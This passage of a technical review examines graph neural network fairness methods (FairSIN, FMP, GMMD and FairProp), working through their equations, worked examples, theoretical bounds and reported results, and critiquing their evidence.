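| GCN | 87.6, gap 6.9 | 68.6, gap 3.8 | 66.8, gap 4.0 |
| Heavier mixed edges | 85.6, gap 6.6 | 68.2, gap 2.6 | 65.7, gap 3.5 |
| Added features before training | 87.6, gap 5.5 | 68.0, gap 1.2 | 66.4, gap 2.5 |
| Added features at every layer | 87.4, gap 5.7 | 68.7, gap 2.2 | 66.4, gap 2.7 |
| Adversary only | 87.3, gap 5.9 | 68.4, gap 2.5 | 65.9, gap 2.0 |
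| Full FairSIN | 87.7, gap 4.6 | 69.3, gap 0.6 | 67.8, gap 1.5 |

The full method has the smallest gap and the highest accuracy on all three graphs, as predicted in the reply. Reweighting existing edges helps least and lowers accuracy by 2 points on Bail, so accuracy can fall even when every edge is kept. Yang and colleagues call the added features the most important part of their design, but on Pokec-z the adversary alone leaves a smaller gap than the added features alone. Most differences between the partial versions are within the variation between runs.

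The tests of δ also depart from the theory. On both Pokec graphs, δ = 1 gave a good balance of accuracy and fairness, but the gap was still shrinking at δ = 10, far past the point where the theory predicts that the groups would swap places. The predicted neighbours evidently don't resemble average members of the other region. A plausible reason is that people with friends in the other region are unusual for their own region and resemble those friends. Their features would then offset much less of the group difference than the calculation assumes.

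## FMP: a fairness correction inside message passing

Fair Message Passing (FMP) computes the gap between the two groups in every propagation layer and then pushes their scores towards each other. FairGAT and FairSIN give neighbours from the other group more influence, but they do not compute this gap during propagation. Jiang and colleagues first proposed FMP in the 2022 preprint that contains the theorem on when averaging increases bias. In the version published at the AAAI conference, *Chasing Fairness in Graphs*, Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023) asked whether a GNN can make fair predictions with an ordinary training loss and an unedited graph. FMP therefore trains on cross-entropy alone and uses the group data only in the propagation step.

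The model has the same two parts as APPNP. An MLP turns each person's features into two scores, one for the positive class and one for the negative. Two propagation layers without trainable weights then spread and correct these scores. The logit is a person's positive score minus their negative score, and the logistic function converts it into the probability of a positive label.

### Adding the gap to the smoothing objective

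Let X hold the MLP's scores, with one row per person and one column per class. FMP looks for the scores F that minimise

½‖F − X‖² + (λs/2) · S(F) + λf · Σⱼ |pⱼ|

S(F) is the sum over edges from the smoothing objective, and λs corresponds to c in that objective. In the new term, pⱼ is the difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities for class j. With two classes, the differences are equal and opposite, so the sum over classes is twice the soft gap. When λf = 0, the new term vanishes and the layers become APPNP's, with α = 1/(1 + λs).

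The absolute value makes this hard to minimise with plain gradient steps. Its slope jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, so a fixed step keeps overshooting once the gap is small. Jiang and colleagues avoid the corner by rewriting the term as a maximum:

λf · |p| = the largest value of u · p for u between −λf and λf

If p is 0.12 and λf is 5, the best choice is u = 5, which gives 0.6, the same as 5 × 0.12. Doing this for each class turns the minimisation into a saddle-point problem:

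min over F, max over u: ½‖F − X‖² + (λs/2) · S(F) + Σⱼ uⱼpⱼ, with every uⱼ between −λf and λf

F changes to lower this value and u changes to raise it. The correction vector u has one entry per class. While a gap remains, u grows in the direction of the gap and pushes F harder to close it. When the gap closes, u stops changing. If u reaches the limit λf first, some of the gap can remain.

Standard solvers for problems like this must solve a smaller optimisation problem at every iteration. Jiang and colleagues adapted a predictor-corrector method that needs only gradient steps and a clipping operation, so a network can run the iterations as layers and backpropagate through them.

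### One layer, with numbers

The algorithm has two step sizes, γ = 1/(1 + λs) for the scores and β = 1/(2γ) for the correction vector. Each layer does the following:

1. Aggregate the neighbours' scores as APPNP does: γX + (1 − γ)ÂF.
2. Push the aggregated scores with the current u, to get provisional scores.
3. Measure the gap p in the provisional scores and add βp to u.
4. Clip each entry of u to the range from −λf to λf.
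5. Go back to the aggregated scores from step 1 and push them with the new u.

The provisional scores serve only to measure the gap. In steps 2 and 5, the push on person i's score for class j is −γ times

Δᵢ · Pᵢⱼ · (uⱼ − Σₖ Pᵢₖuₖ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the predicted probability, and Δᵢ is 1/n₁ for a member of group 1 and −1/n₀ for a member of group 0, with n₁ and n₀ the group sizes. The sign of Δᵢ sends the two groups in opposite directions.

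Suppose each group has 50 members, the soft gap after aggregation is 0.12, and λs = 1, so γ = ½ and β = 1. If u starts at zero, step 2 changes nothing, and step 3 sets u to 0.12 for the positive class and −0.12 for the negative class. Any λf above 0.12 leaves these values unchanged.

For a member of the higher-scoring group whose probability is 0.7, the average of u, weighted by this person's probabilities, is 0.7 × 0.12 − 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.048. The expression for the positive class is (1/50) × 0.7 × (0.12 − 0.048) = 0.001. Multiplying by γ gives 0.0005, which is subtracted from the positive score and added to the negative one. The logit, their difference, falls by 0.001, and the probability falls from 0.7 to 0.6998.

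That is far too little to matter. If everyone had a probability near 0.7, closing a gap of 0.12 by moving both groups equally would take a logit shift of about 0.29 for each group, nearly 300 times as much. The push grows from layer to layer because u accumulates, but FMP has only two layers.

### The push shrinks as groups grow

The example has a factor of 1/50 because each of the 50 people in a group has equal weight in the group average. With 5,000 people per group, the push would be a hundred times smaller. A penalty in the training loss has the same factor, but the contributions of all members add up when they adjust the shared weights, so the group size cancels. FMP moves each person's score separately, so the factor remains.

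Running more layers would not remove the problem, because it comes from the objective. The term ½‖F − X‖² is a sum over people, while the gap is a difference of averages. Shifting a whole group of n people therefore increases the sum n times as much as shifting one person, but the benefit doesn't grow with n. Even the exact minimiser moves a logit by at most about λf/n.

Jiang and colleagues searched λf values of 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 100. The smaller region on Pokec-z has about 24,000 users, so with λf = 100 the limit is about 0.004, or a tenth of a percentage point in probability. On the NBA graph, where the smaller group has just over 100 players, the same λf gives a limit close to 1, which is more than 200 times larger and enough to reverse many decisions.

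Two layers are also too few for u to reach that limit. With λs = 1 and u starting at zero, no entry of u can exceed 2 after two layers, even if the gap were 100 percentage points. Under the printed equations, λf = 5 and λf = 100 would then give identical models. With a steady gap of 0.12, u would need 42 layers to reach 5.

Jiang and colleagues list only 500 users with a known region in the training data of each Pokec graph. If the correction used only those users, each push would be more than a hundred times larger, but it would directly reach fewer than 1% of the graph's users.

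### Is the problem convex?

Kariotakis and Konar object that the fairness term is not convex, so FMP's layers are not guaranteed to approach the best solution. A convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points, and descent on a convex problem can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the best solution. FMP's term is not convex because it measures the gap between the groups in probabilities. Suppose each group has one member, and the second member's probability stays at 0.5. The gap is 0 when the first member's logit is 0, and 0.48 when it is 4. At a logit of 2, halfway between, the gap is 0.38, which is above the 0.24 on the straight line.

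The objection is correct about the fairness term but weaker for the whole objective. The term ½‖F − X‖² has curvature 1 in every direction. With two classes, the fairness term can curve downwards by at most about 0.39 · λf/n for any one person, where n is the size of the smaller group. The factor 1/n, which makes the correction weak, therefore also keeps the sum convex whenever the smaller group has more than about 0.39 · λf members. For λf = 100 that is about 39 people, fewer than in any group in these datasets.

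The objection would apply again if the correction were much stronger. In a sensitivity test, Jiang and colleagues also tried λf = 1,000, for which the smaller group would need 385 members, but on the NBA graph it has just over 100. The convergence theory for the predictor-corrector method also assumes that the gap is a linear function of the scores, but converting scores to probabilities makes it nonlinear. In any case, two layers are too few for convergence to matter much.

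*Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* makes the related criticism that FMP lacks a direct theoretical explanation of how its propagation lowers the usual fairness metrics. Its objective contains the soft gap, but no theorem bounds the gap that remains after two layers.

### What an auditor can see

Jiang and colleagues present FMP's visible use of the sensitive attribute, which they call transparency in fairness, as one of its main advantages. A penalty or an adversary changes the weights during training, and an edited graph changes the edges, but an auditor can't tell from the weights or edges what effect the group data had. To measure that effect, the auditor would have to train another model without the fairness method. FMP uses the attribute at one identifiable point, so the auditor can compare each person's scores before and after the correction using only the trained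 model and the test data.

The comparison doesn't fully measure the attribute's influence as the paper defines it, which is the difference between the fair model and a model trained without the attribute. Training backpropagates through the correction, so the MLP's weights adapt to it, and switching the correction off in a trained FMP doesn't recover the model you would get by training without it. The scores entering the second layer's correction also already include the first layer's correction, spread through the neighbours.

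The weights can even work against the correction. Cross-entropy does not reward a small gap, so where the groups' true labels differ, training can lower the loss by moving the groups' MLP scores further apart before the correction, which offsets part of the push. An auditor who saw a large push could not tell how much of it was due to this widening.

FMP also needs everyone's group at prediction time, which Jiang and colleagues name as a limitation. Two people with the same features and neighbours get different scores if they belong to different groups, so FMP would fail the flip test that NIFTY trains for. However, few decisions would change with pushes as small as the one in the example.

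### Results in the original tests

The table shows accuracy and the hard demographic parity gap, averaged over five runs. ML1 is a simpler version of FMP that follows the gradient of the objective directly, without accumulating a correction vector.

| Model | Pokec-z accuracy | Pokec-z gap | Pokec-n accuracy | Pokec-n gap | NBA accuracy | NBA gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 70.48 | 1.61 | 72.48 | 1.53 | 65.56 | 22.37 |
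| GCN | 71.78 | 3.25 | 73.09 | 3.48 | 61.90 | 23.70 |
| APPNP | 66.91 | 3.90 | 69.80 | 1.98 | 63.80 | 26.51 |
| ML1 | 70.42 | 2.35 | 72.36 | 1.47 | 72.70 | 26.46 |
| FMP | 70.50 | 0.81 | 72.16 | 0.66 | 73.33 | 18.92 |

FMP has the smallest parity gap on all three graphs. On Pokec-z, its gap is three quarters smaller than the GCN's, and its accuracy is 1.3 points lower. The MLP, which does not use friendships, is as accurate as FMP there, so FMP seems to have lost the accuracy that the GCN gained from the edges. The MLP's gap is 0.8 points wider than FMP's but varies by 1.3 points between runs.

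On NBA, FMP is the most accurate model in the table, but it leaves a gap of almost 19 points. Jiang and colleagues also state that FMP has the smallest equal opportunity gap on every dataset, but their results contradict this. On Pokec-n, the jumping knowledge network has a gap of 0.7 against FMP's 1.5, though it is far less accurate. On NBA, a GAT has a gap of 13.0 against FMP's 13.3.

Jiang and colleagues then compared FMP with two training methods, a parity penalty and an adversary applied to the GNN's output. They added each one to an MLP, a GCN, a GAT and a simplified GCN, varied its weight, and plotted accuracy against the parity gap. FMP had a better trade-off than most of the others. But FMP's grid had 77 settings (seven values of λf times eleven of λs), while the penalty and the adversary each had about ten. If FMP's curve draws on all 77, some of its advantage may be luck, since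 the best of many noisy results looks better than the best of a few. The choice of backbone also matters, because the same penalty gave very different curves on different ones.

FMP has a clearer advantage in speed. It took 15% longer to train than an MLP on Pokec-z and 47% longer on Pokec-n, but less time than APPNP. Adding an adversary to a GCN raised its training time by 89%, while adding a penalty raised it by 6%.

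### A mismatch between the equations and the results

The printed equations can't explain the smaller gaps on Pokec. If u starts at zero, the two layers together shift a logit by at most about 1.5/n, whatever the values of λs and λf. For the smaller region on Pokec-z, that bound is 0.00006, which would change almost no decisions.

Other results in the paper point to a stronger correction than the equations give. In the equations, ML1 applies the largest allowed push at once while FMP builds up from zero, so ML1 should have the smaller gap, but its gap is larger on all three graphs. In plots of the final scores, the groups are more thoroughly mixed when FMP uses the attribute than when it doesn't, and a shift of 0.00006 could not produce that difference. Jiang and colleagues also found that λf affects the trade-off. They described it as a step size for updating u, but in their equations it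 is only the limit on u. The most likely explanation is that the implementation scales the correction by a factor missing from the equations.

The smoothing weight may also explain part of the result. The grid for λs includes 0, at which FMP ignores the graph and becomes an MLP with a correction, and 0.01, at which it nearly does. Jiang and colleagues found accuracy and the parity gap extremely sensitive to λs, with larger values raising both on the Pokec graphs. FMP's accuracy on both graphs is within 0.4 points of the MLP's, as expected if λs was small. If it was, FMP's parity gap would be narrower than the GCN's largely because FMP uses the friendships less. Either way, the table is weak evidence for the correction as the equations define it.

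### Re-runs by other researchers

Two later papers compared their own methods with FMP. *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* also compared FMP with a GCN and a GCN trained with an added MMD penalty, over five runs on each dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy, GCN → FMP | Gap, GCN → FMP | Gap, GCN with MMD penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 73.44 → 72.53 | 35.17 → 6.48 | 7.56 |
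| Credit | 73.67 → 75.81 | 12.86 → 5.20 | 2.28 |
| Bail | 84.56 → 83.69 | 7.35 → 6.85 | 7.33 |

FMP did well on German, where it removed more than four fifths of the gap while losing about one point of accuracy, although the penalty did nearly as well. The result on Credit is unstable, as the gap varied by 5.4 points between runs, more than its average. Accuracy and F1 on Credit both moved towards the values they would have if every client were labelled positive, so some runs may have approved nearly everyone while others kept a large gap. On Bail, neither FMP nor the penalty achieved much.

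Kariotakis and Konar ran FMP 20 times on each of four datasets and compared it with APPNP, the most similar method without a fairness correction. For competing methods, they used the original authors' code and reported settings where available.

| Dataset | Accuracy, APPNP → FMP | Gap, APPNP → FMP |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 80.9 → 81.2 | 3.5 → 3.5 |
| Recidivism | 67.1 → 69.8 | 18.4 → 19.1 |
| Pokec-z | 67.6 → 65.8 | 5.2 → 3.9 |
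| Pokec-n | 67.7 → 65.3 | 6.6 → 1.7 |

On Credit and Recidivism, FMP was at least as accurate as APPNP but did not narrow the gap. On each Pokec graph, it narrowed the gap, by almost 5 points on Pokec-n, but lost about 2 points of accuracy. These figures don't isolate the effect of the correction, because APPNP ran ten propagation steps and the original FMP has only two, and fewer steps alone could change both the accuracy and the gap.

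The data also differ from those in the earlier tests. The sensitive attribute on Pokec is gender here, while Jiang and colleagues used region, so the two sets of Pokec results measure different gaps. The Recidivism graph has 6,172 defendants and seven features, compared with 18,876 defendants in the usual version. That may be why its gap is much wider and its accuracy much lower than on Bail in the other re-run.

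Kariotakis and Konar also adapted FMP to regression by replacing its classification output with a linear one. FMP's formula for the fairness correction is derived from the function that turns scores into class probabilities, so the derivation doesn't cover a linear output. In predicting how complete a user's profile was, FMP left a difference between men's and women's average predictions of 0.096 on Pokec-z and 0.154 on Pokec-n. APPNP, which has no fairness correction, had slightly smaller differences of 0.091 and 0.152.

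## GMMD: the same measure as a penalty and as a propagation rule

FMP corrects only the difference between the groups' average predictions. GMMD also builds fairness into message passing, but it uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the groups' whole distributions. Huaisheng Zhu, Fu and colleagues proposed it in *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks*. They also trained an ordinary GCN with MMD as a penalty in the loss, which lets us compare the effects of using the same measure in the loss and in message passing.

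### From the objective to the update

GMMD looks for the scores F that minimise

½‖F − X‖² + (λs/2) · S(F) + λf · MMD²(F)

As in FMP, X holds an MLP's scores for each person and S(F) is the smoothing term. The kernel in MMD is k = exp(−α‖Fᵢ − Fⱼ‖²), so a larger α means that two people count as similar only if their scores are closer. One gradient step of size γ = 1/(1 + λs) gives one layer:

Fᵢ′ = γXᵢ + (1 − γ)(ÂF)ᵢ + 4γλfα · Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ(Fⱼ − Fᵢ)

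The first two terms are APPNP's update. The third term sums over everyone in the graph, including people with no edge to person i. If i and j belong to different groups, Pᵢⱼ is k/(n₀n₁), where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes, and i's score moves towards j's. If both belong to the same group of n people, Pᵢⱼ is −k/n², and i's score moves away from j's. People with similar scores have the most influence on each other.

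Suppose group A has two members with scores of 2 and 1, and group B has two with scores of 0 and −1. With α, λs and λf all equal to 1, the third term changes the scores as follows. The last column shows GMMD-S, a variant that needs less computation and keeps only the attraction between groups.

| Group | Score | After GMMD's push | After GMMD-S's push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.17 | 1.98 |
| A | 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
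| B | 0 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| B | −1 | −1.17 | −0.98 |

In GMMD, the two people in the middle move towards each other, but the person at 2 moves further from group B. That person is so far from B that their kernel similarity to it is small, so the repulsion from the other member of A is stronger than the attraction towards B.

The distance between the group averages falls from 2.00 to 1.78 in both versions. The pushes between two members of the same group are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the group's average.

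### The cheaper variant and its sign

GMMD-S replaces MMD in the objective with minus the average similarity between members of different groups. It skips the comparisons within each group, but this shortened training by less than 10% on each dataset in Huaisheng Zhu and colleagues' experiments (from 16.8 to 15.2 seconds on German, for example).

Dropping the repulsion also changes which scores the objective favors. MMD is zero whenever the two groups have the same distribution, however spread out it is, whereas the similarity between groups is highest when everyone has the same score. So in GMMD-S, only the term ‖F − X‖² and the training loss discourage identical scores.

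The published formula for GMMD-S has a sign error. It gives people in different groups the weight −k/(n₀n₁), which would push them apart and move the person at 1 in the example to 1.20. Gradient descent on minus the similarity raises the similarity, so the weight should be +k/(n₀n₁). The derivation in the paper's appendix also arrives at a pull towards the other group, but the wrong sign reappears in the definition of the weights.

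### Sampling, and how strong the push is

Comparing everyone with everyone on Credit would take 900 million kernel values, so in each training epoch GMMD draws an equal number of people from each group and applies the push only to them. The sample sizes were 100 for German, 200 for Bail and 6,000 for Credit. On German, using everyone gave about the same results. The Credit figure is odd because the smaller age group has only about 2,700 members. Even if 6,000 is the total for both groups, some people would have to be drawn twice. The training algorithm also does not specify who receives the push when the model makes predictions.

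GMMD shares FMP's weakness that the push on each person shrinks as the number of people in the formula grows. Huaisheng Zhu and colleagues recommend a λf of 1 to 5 and a λs of 0.5 to 1, and the largest α they tested is 1. With the strongest combination of these values, and the sample sizes in place of n₀ and n₁, one layer can move a person's scores by at most 0.11 on German, 0.06 on Bail and 0.002 on Credit. A shift of 0.11 can reverse a borderline decision, but a shift of 0.002 would change almost no decisions.

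### What the theorems bound

Huaisheng Zhu and colleagues support GMMD with two theorems about a two-layer model. One bounds the soft gap by a constant times the sum of two quantities: the distance between the groups' average representations, and about ten times Δ, the largest deviation of any person's features from the overall mean. The other bounds the distance between the group averages by

(3 − q) · C₃ + C₂, with q = (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · (average similarity between the groups)

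C₂ and C₃ depend on the input features and the group sizes, so the method can influence only q. They justify GMMD-S by arguing that raising the similarity between groups lowers the bound and therefore makes predictions fairer.

The bound barely changes, however. The German dataset has roughly 300 people in one group and 700 in the other, so q can't exceed 0.005, and the bracket stays between 2.995 and 3. For large groups, the whole bound is about 10 times the distance between the groups' average input features, plus 22 times Δ. A layer that left every score unchanged would easily satisfy it. The weight λf doesn't appear because the proof gives every term of the update a weight of one.

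Combining the two theorems gives a bound on the soft gap that, in ordinary cases, also exceeds any possible gap. With a single yes-or-no feature, Δ is at least one half. If the classifier's weights have norm 1, the bound is at least 4, while a gap can be at most 1. Kariotakis and Konar's bound uses the average spread of the final representations within each group, so one unusual person affects it much less.

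The proof contains a more useful expression before its final simplifications. There, each layer multiplies the distance between the group averages by 1 − (β₀ + β₁) − q, where β₀ and β₁ are the average shares of neighbours from the other group. If a share h of everyone's neighbours comes from their own group, this equals 2h − 1 − q, which is the earlier factor for plain averaging minus a small extra reduction q. To reach the published bound, Huaisheng Zhu and colleagues change the minus sign before β₀ + β₁ to a plus and then set the sum to its maximum of 2. This makes edges between groups look harmful, although they bring the averages together.

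### Penalty against propagation

The table compares GMMD and GMMD-S with a plain GCN and a GCN with an MMD penalty on its output. Each cell gives the average and standard deviation over five runs, in percent for accuracy and percentage points for the demographic parity gap.

| Dataset | Measure | GCN | MMD penalty | GMMD | GMMD-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Gap | 35.17 ± 7.27 | 7.56 ± 7.49 | 2.09 ± 1.60 | 0.90 ± 0.44 |
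| German | Accuracy | 73.44 ± 1.09 | 69.99 ± 0.56 | 72.28 ± 1.64 | 71.87 ± 1.24 |
| Credit | Gap | 12.86 ± 0.09 | 2.28 ± 1.33 | 1.55 ± 1.99 | 2.27 ± 1.75 |
| Credit | Accuracy | 73.67 ± 0.03 | 76.13 ± 0.35 | 78.11 ± 0.30 | 78.08 ± 0.36 |
| Bail | Gap | 7.35 ± 0.72 | 7.33 ± 1.05 | 2.83 ± 1.99 | 1.68 ± 1.34 |
| Bail | Accuracy | 84.56 ± 0.68 | 84.41 ± 0.40 | 84.95 ± 1.63 | 85.62 ± 0.45 |

GMMD has a smaller average gap and a higher average accuracy than the penalty on all three datasets. But the difference in gaps is clearly larger than the noise only on Bail, where it is 4.5 points with a standard error of about 1.0. On German it is 5.5 points with a standard error of 3.4, which is large because the penalty's gap varied between runs by as much as its average. On Credit it is 0.7 points with a standard error of 1.1.

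GMMD's accuracy advantage is about three standard errors on German, almost ten on Credit, and negligible on Bail. GMMD-S does better than the penalty there, with a gap 5.7 points smaller and accuracy 1.2 points higher.

GMMD's gain in accuracy on Credit is not very impressive, because labelling every client positive would give almost the same scores. GMMD's accuracy is 78.11 and its F1 is 87.57, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Ye and colleagues warned about this shortcut. GMMD ranks clients somewhat better than the penalty, with an AUC of 71.6 against 69.8, but the plain GCN reaches 73.9.

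On German, where approving everyone gives 70% accuracy, the penalised GCN does no better than that, while GMMD is 2 points better. GMMD loses most of this advantage with other backbones, reaching 70.3% with GIN and 70.7% with GAT, both with fairness gaps below half a point. The results with these backbones are better on Bail, where the gap fell from 8.6 to 3.6 points with GIN and from 5.7 to 1.2 with GAT, at about the same accuracy or higher.

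The figures in the GCN column match, to the last decimal, those in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage* (2022), which introduced FairVGNN, a method that masks features related to the group. The GCN baseline therefore came from another team's runs. Huaisheng Zhu and colleagues also made copying errors. For NIFTY on German they report a gap of 13.56, but the earlier paper gives 5.73 for NIFTY with a GCN and 13.56 for a plain GIN. For the plain GIN they report 35.17, which is the GCN's gap. These errors don't affect the comparison between the penalty and GMMD, but they exaggerate GMMD's lead over other methods.

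### What else differs between the two models

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where MMD acts, because the two models differ in other ways too. The penalty acts on the output of a GCN, which averages features over neighbors and transforms them in the same layer. GMMD first runs an MLP on each person's own features and then spreads the scores over the graph. At the recommended λs, each layer gives the person's own MLP scores between half and two thirds of the weight.

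In an ablation on the German dataset, Huaisheng Zhu and colleagues switched off the smoothing term, the fairness term or both. With both off, the layers return the MLP's scores unchanged, so this version does not use the graph.

| Smoothing | Fairness term | Gap | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 2.92 ± 1.50 | 73.20 | 69.01 |
| On | Off | 6.09 ± 1.56 | 74.40 | 73.75 |
| Off | On | 0.78 ± 0.42 | 70.80 | 67.08 |
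| On | On | 2.09 ± 1.60 | 72.28 | 74.03 |

Without any fairness term, GMMD's gap on German is already 6.09 points, against 35.17 for the GCN and 7.56 for the GCN with the penalty. Most of GMMD's improvement over the GCN therefore comes from the change of architecture. The fairness term lowers the gap by a further 4 points, about four standard errors, and reduces accuracy by about 2 points. The MLP alone has nearly the same gap as the full model and slightly higher accuracy. Its AUC is 5 points lower, but that figure varies by 6 points between runs.

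Huaisheng Zhu and colleagues did not run a controlled comparison, which would add the MMD penalty to the version with smoothing and no fairness term so that only the position of MMD changed. They also report no ablation of the fairness term on Bail, where GMMD's advantage is clearest. FMP is a rough substitute because it has the same MLP and smoothing with a different correction. It left a gap of 6.9 points on Bail in the same experiments, which suggests that the architecture alone doesn't explain GMMD's gap of 2.8 points. The correction in the published equations, at most 0.06 per layer, doesn't explain it well either, so the implementation may use a stronger one.

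The other difference is tuning. Huaisheng Zhu and colleagues tried four values of α, four MLP depths, three learning rates and four weight decays for GMMD, or 192 combinations before counting λs and λf. For the baselines, they took the search space from the FairVGNN paper. That paper's comparisons don't include an MMD penalty, so it is unclear how widely they searched the penalty's weight.

The result on Bail suggests that the weight was too small. A strong enough penalty always narrows the gap, but here the gap was 7.35 points without the penalty and 7.33 with it. If the penalty used the same kernel with α = 1, a soft gap of 7 points would add only about 0.02 to the loss at a weight of 1, which the cross-entropy could easily outweigh. The failure on Bail may therefore be due more to this setting than to penalties in general.

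### Stronger smoothing helps on one graph and hurts on another

Huaisheng Zhu and colleagues also varied λs, which sets how strongly linked people's scores pull together. A larger λs widened the parity gap on German but narrowed it on Bail. They attribute this to sensitive homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group, which is about 80% on German and 52% on Bail. Pulling linked people's scores together on German mostly makes scores alike within each group, while on Bail it also brings the groups' scores closer to each other.

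In the ablation on the German dataset, turning smoothing on raised the gap from 2.9 to 6.1 points without the fairness term and from 0.8 to 2.1 points with it.

Homophily doesn't fully explain the difference. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage* proves that one layer of averaging multiplies the distance between the group averages by the same factor, 2h − 1. The factor is about 0.6 on German and 0.04 on Bail, so the averages move closer on both graphs. But whether the gap widens depends on the earlier condition for two equal groups, that (2h − 1)² times the number of averaged values exceeds 1. The product is about 16 on German and 0.05 on Bail, which agrees with the direction of both results.

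Lin, Kang and colleagues similarly conclude that message passing can amplify bias when a node's neighbours are unbalanced between groups. Their method, BeMap, samples neighbours to balance the groups. Still, the finding on Bail conflicts with the comparison by Qian and colleagues, in which a GCN had a much wider gap than an MLP. A GCN differs from an MLP in more than smoothing strength, and GMMD's fairness term may change how its gap responds to λs.

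Accuracy depends on a different kind of homophily, the share of edges that join people with the same label. This share is 81% on Bail, where accuracy rose with λs and then levelled off. On German it is 59%, and accuracy fell when λs was very small or very large. Adding layers had a more uniform effect, with accuracy first rising and then falling while the gaps kept shrinking.

### An outside test on regression

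Few other researchers have tested GMMD. The *PyGDebias* library, for example, implements 13 graph-fairness methods according to its PyPI page, and GMMD is not one of them. Park and Lim did use it as a baseline for FnRGNN, where the model predicts a quantity. GMMD adapts to this task more naturally than FMP because GMMD's update compares scores directly.

On both Pokec graphs, GMMD had the lowest prediction error of the five models but the largest difference between the groups' average predictions. On Pokec-z, its squared error was 0.034, compared with 0.062 for FnRGNN and 0.433 for a GCN trained to match the groups' averages. Its difference in averages was 0.075, compared with 0.017 for FnRGNN and 0.008 for the GCN. On German, its error of 1.75 was the second highest, after EDITS, and its difference in averages was also the second largest.

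GMMD's low error on Pokec probably comes from its architecture, which keeps much of each user's own information, while a GCN averages it with the neighbours'. The large difference between groups would be consistent with a weak push toward fairness on graphs of more than 66,000 people.

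## FairProp: equal group averages at every step

FMP and GMMD push people's scores towards the other group, but each push shrinks as the groups grow, so on large graphs the updates as printed change almost no decisions. FairProp, which Kariotakis and Konar published in October 2026, instead shifts each group's scores after every propagation step so that all groups have exactly the same average. GMMD's theorem in *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* only bounds the distance between the group averages after two layers, whereas in FairProp that distance is zero after every layer. The shift depends on a person's group, so the model needs everyone's group at prediction time too.

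### A bound made of averages and spread

FairProp's design follows from the upper bound on the soft gap mentioned earlier, which can be derived in a few steps. Suppose the classifier gives each person a score z and the logistic function p turns it into a probability. Let m_A and m_B be the two groups' average scores. Adding and subtracting p(m_A) and p(m_B) splits the soft gap into three parts:

[avg of p(z) in A − p(m_A)] + [p(m_A) − p(m_B)] + [p(m_B) − avg of p(z) in B]

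The slope of the logistic function is never more than ¼, so the middle part is at most a quarter of the distance between m_A and m_B. Each outer part is at most a quarter of the average distance between a member's score and the group's average score, and that average distance never exceeds the standard deviation. Hence

soft gap ≤ ¼ · ( |m_A − m_B| + sd_A + sd_B )

Kariotakis and Konar prove the same result for representations with many coordinates and for any number of groups:

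soft gap ≤ (L/√2) · ( ‖W‖ · D + 2 · max √tr(W C Wᵀ) )

D is the largest distance between two groups' average representations, W contains the classifier's weights, and C is the covariance matrix of the representations within a group. The maximum is taken over the groups. L is an upper bound on the slope of the function that produces the probabilities, and is ½ for softmax.

The bound is loose. If group A has scores of 1, 2 and 3 and group B has scores of −1, 0 and 1, the averages are 2 and 0 and both standard deviations are 0.82. The bound is then 0.91, but the actual soft gap is 0.35. If both groups had scores of 0, 1 and 2, the gap would be zero, but the bound would still be 0.41, because it adds the two standard deviations instead of comparing them.

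This bound is still much tighter than the one Kose and Shen derived for FairGAT, whose spread term grows with the square root of the number of nodes. On Pokec-z, the FairGAT bound is smaller than the largest possible gap only if every score is within about 0.005 of its group average.

In regression, where the output is linear, the outer parts vanish. In link prediction, the model scores a pair of nodes by the inner product of their representations, and the bound again includes the spread. This bound covers the predicted probability, whereas earlier bounds for link prediction covered the score before the logistic function.

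### The shift

FairProp starts like APPNP, with an MLP that turns each person's features into scores X. Each layer then does two things:

1. Propagate: G = (1 − α)ÂF + αX.
2. Shift: for each person i, new Fᵢ = Gᵢ + (average of G over everyone) − (average of G over i's group).

If group A has scores 1, 2 and 3 and group B has scores −1, 0 and 1, the overall average is 1 and the group averages are 2 and 0. Everyone in A moves down by 1 and everyone in B moves up by 1, so both groups end up with 0, 1 and 2. The order and spacing of the scores within each group stay the same. A model that approves anyone with a score above 0 would approve all three people in A and one in B before the shift, and two in each group afterwards.

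A gradient step of size 1 on half the squared difference between the averages would move each person by that difference divided by the size of their group. Here that is 2/3, or about 0.67, which leaves a difference of 0.67. With 3,000 people in each group instead of three, the step would move everyone by 0.0007, and halving the difference would take about 1,000 steps. FairProp's shift is 1 in both cases because it depends on the averages, not the group sizes.

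The shift is the smallest change, in total squared distance, that makes the group averages equal. It has no trainable weights and takes little compute compared with propagation. During backpropagation, the gradient goes through the same operation, which removes any part of the gradient that would move one group's average relative to another's. The MLP therefore can't offset the correction by moving the groups' scores further apart, as it can in FMP.

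Equal averages have an exact meaning for linear models. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing a chosen concept from a neural network's internal representations, proves that two statements are each equivalent to equal group averages:

- no linear classifier can predict the group from the representation better than a constant guess;
- every linear predictor has the same average output in every group.

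The second statement is the reason FairProp can reach a gap of exactly zero in regression. Neither covers a decision with a cut-off.

### A tolerance and a variance term

Exact equality may remove information needed for the task, so Kariotakis and Konar also define a version with a tolerance δ. This version leaves a coordinate unchanged if the group averages differ by at most δ, and otherwise shifts the groups just enough to reduce the difference to δ. In the example, with δ = 0.5, the difference of 2 exceeds the tolerance by 1.5, so each group moves by 0.75. The scores become 0.25, 1.25, 2.25 and −0.25, 0.75, 1.75.

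The tolerance δ applies to each coordinate separately, but the bound uses the distance over all coordinates, which can be up to 8δ for the link prediction model's 64 coordinates. With more than two groups, the method compares each group only with one reference group, so two other groups can differ by up to 2δ in each coordinate. The shift then also has no simple formula, so the layer computes it iteratively with Dykstra's algorithm.

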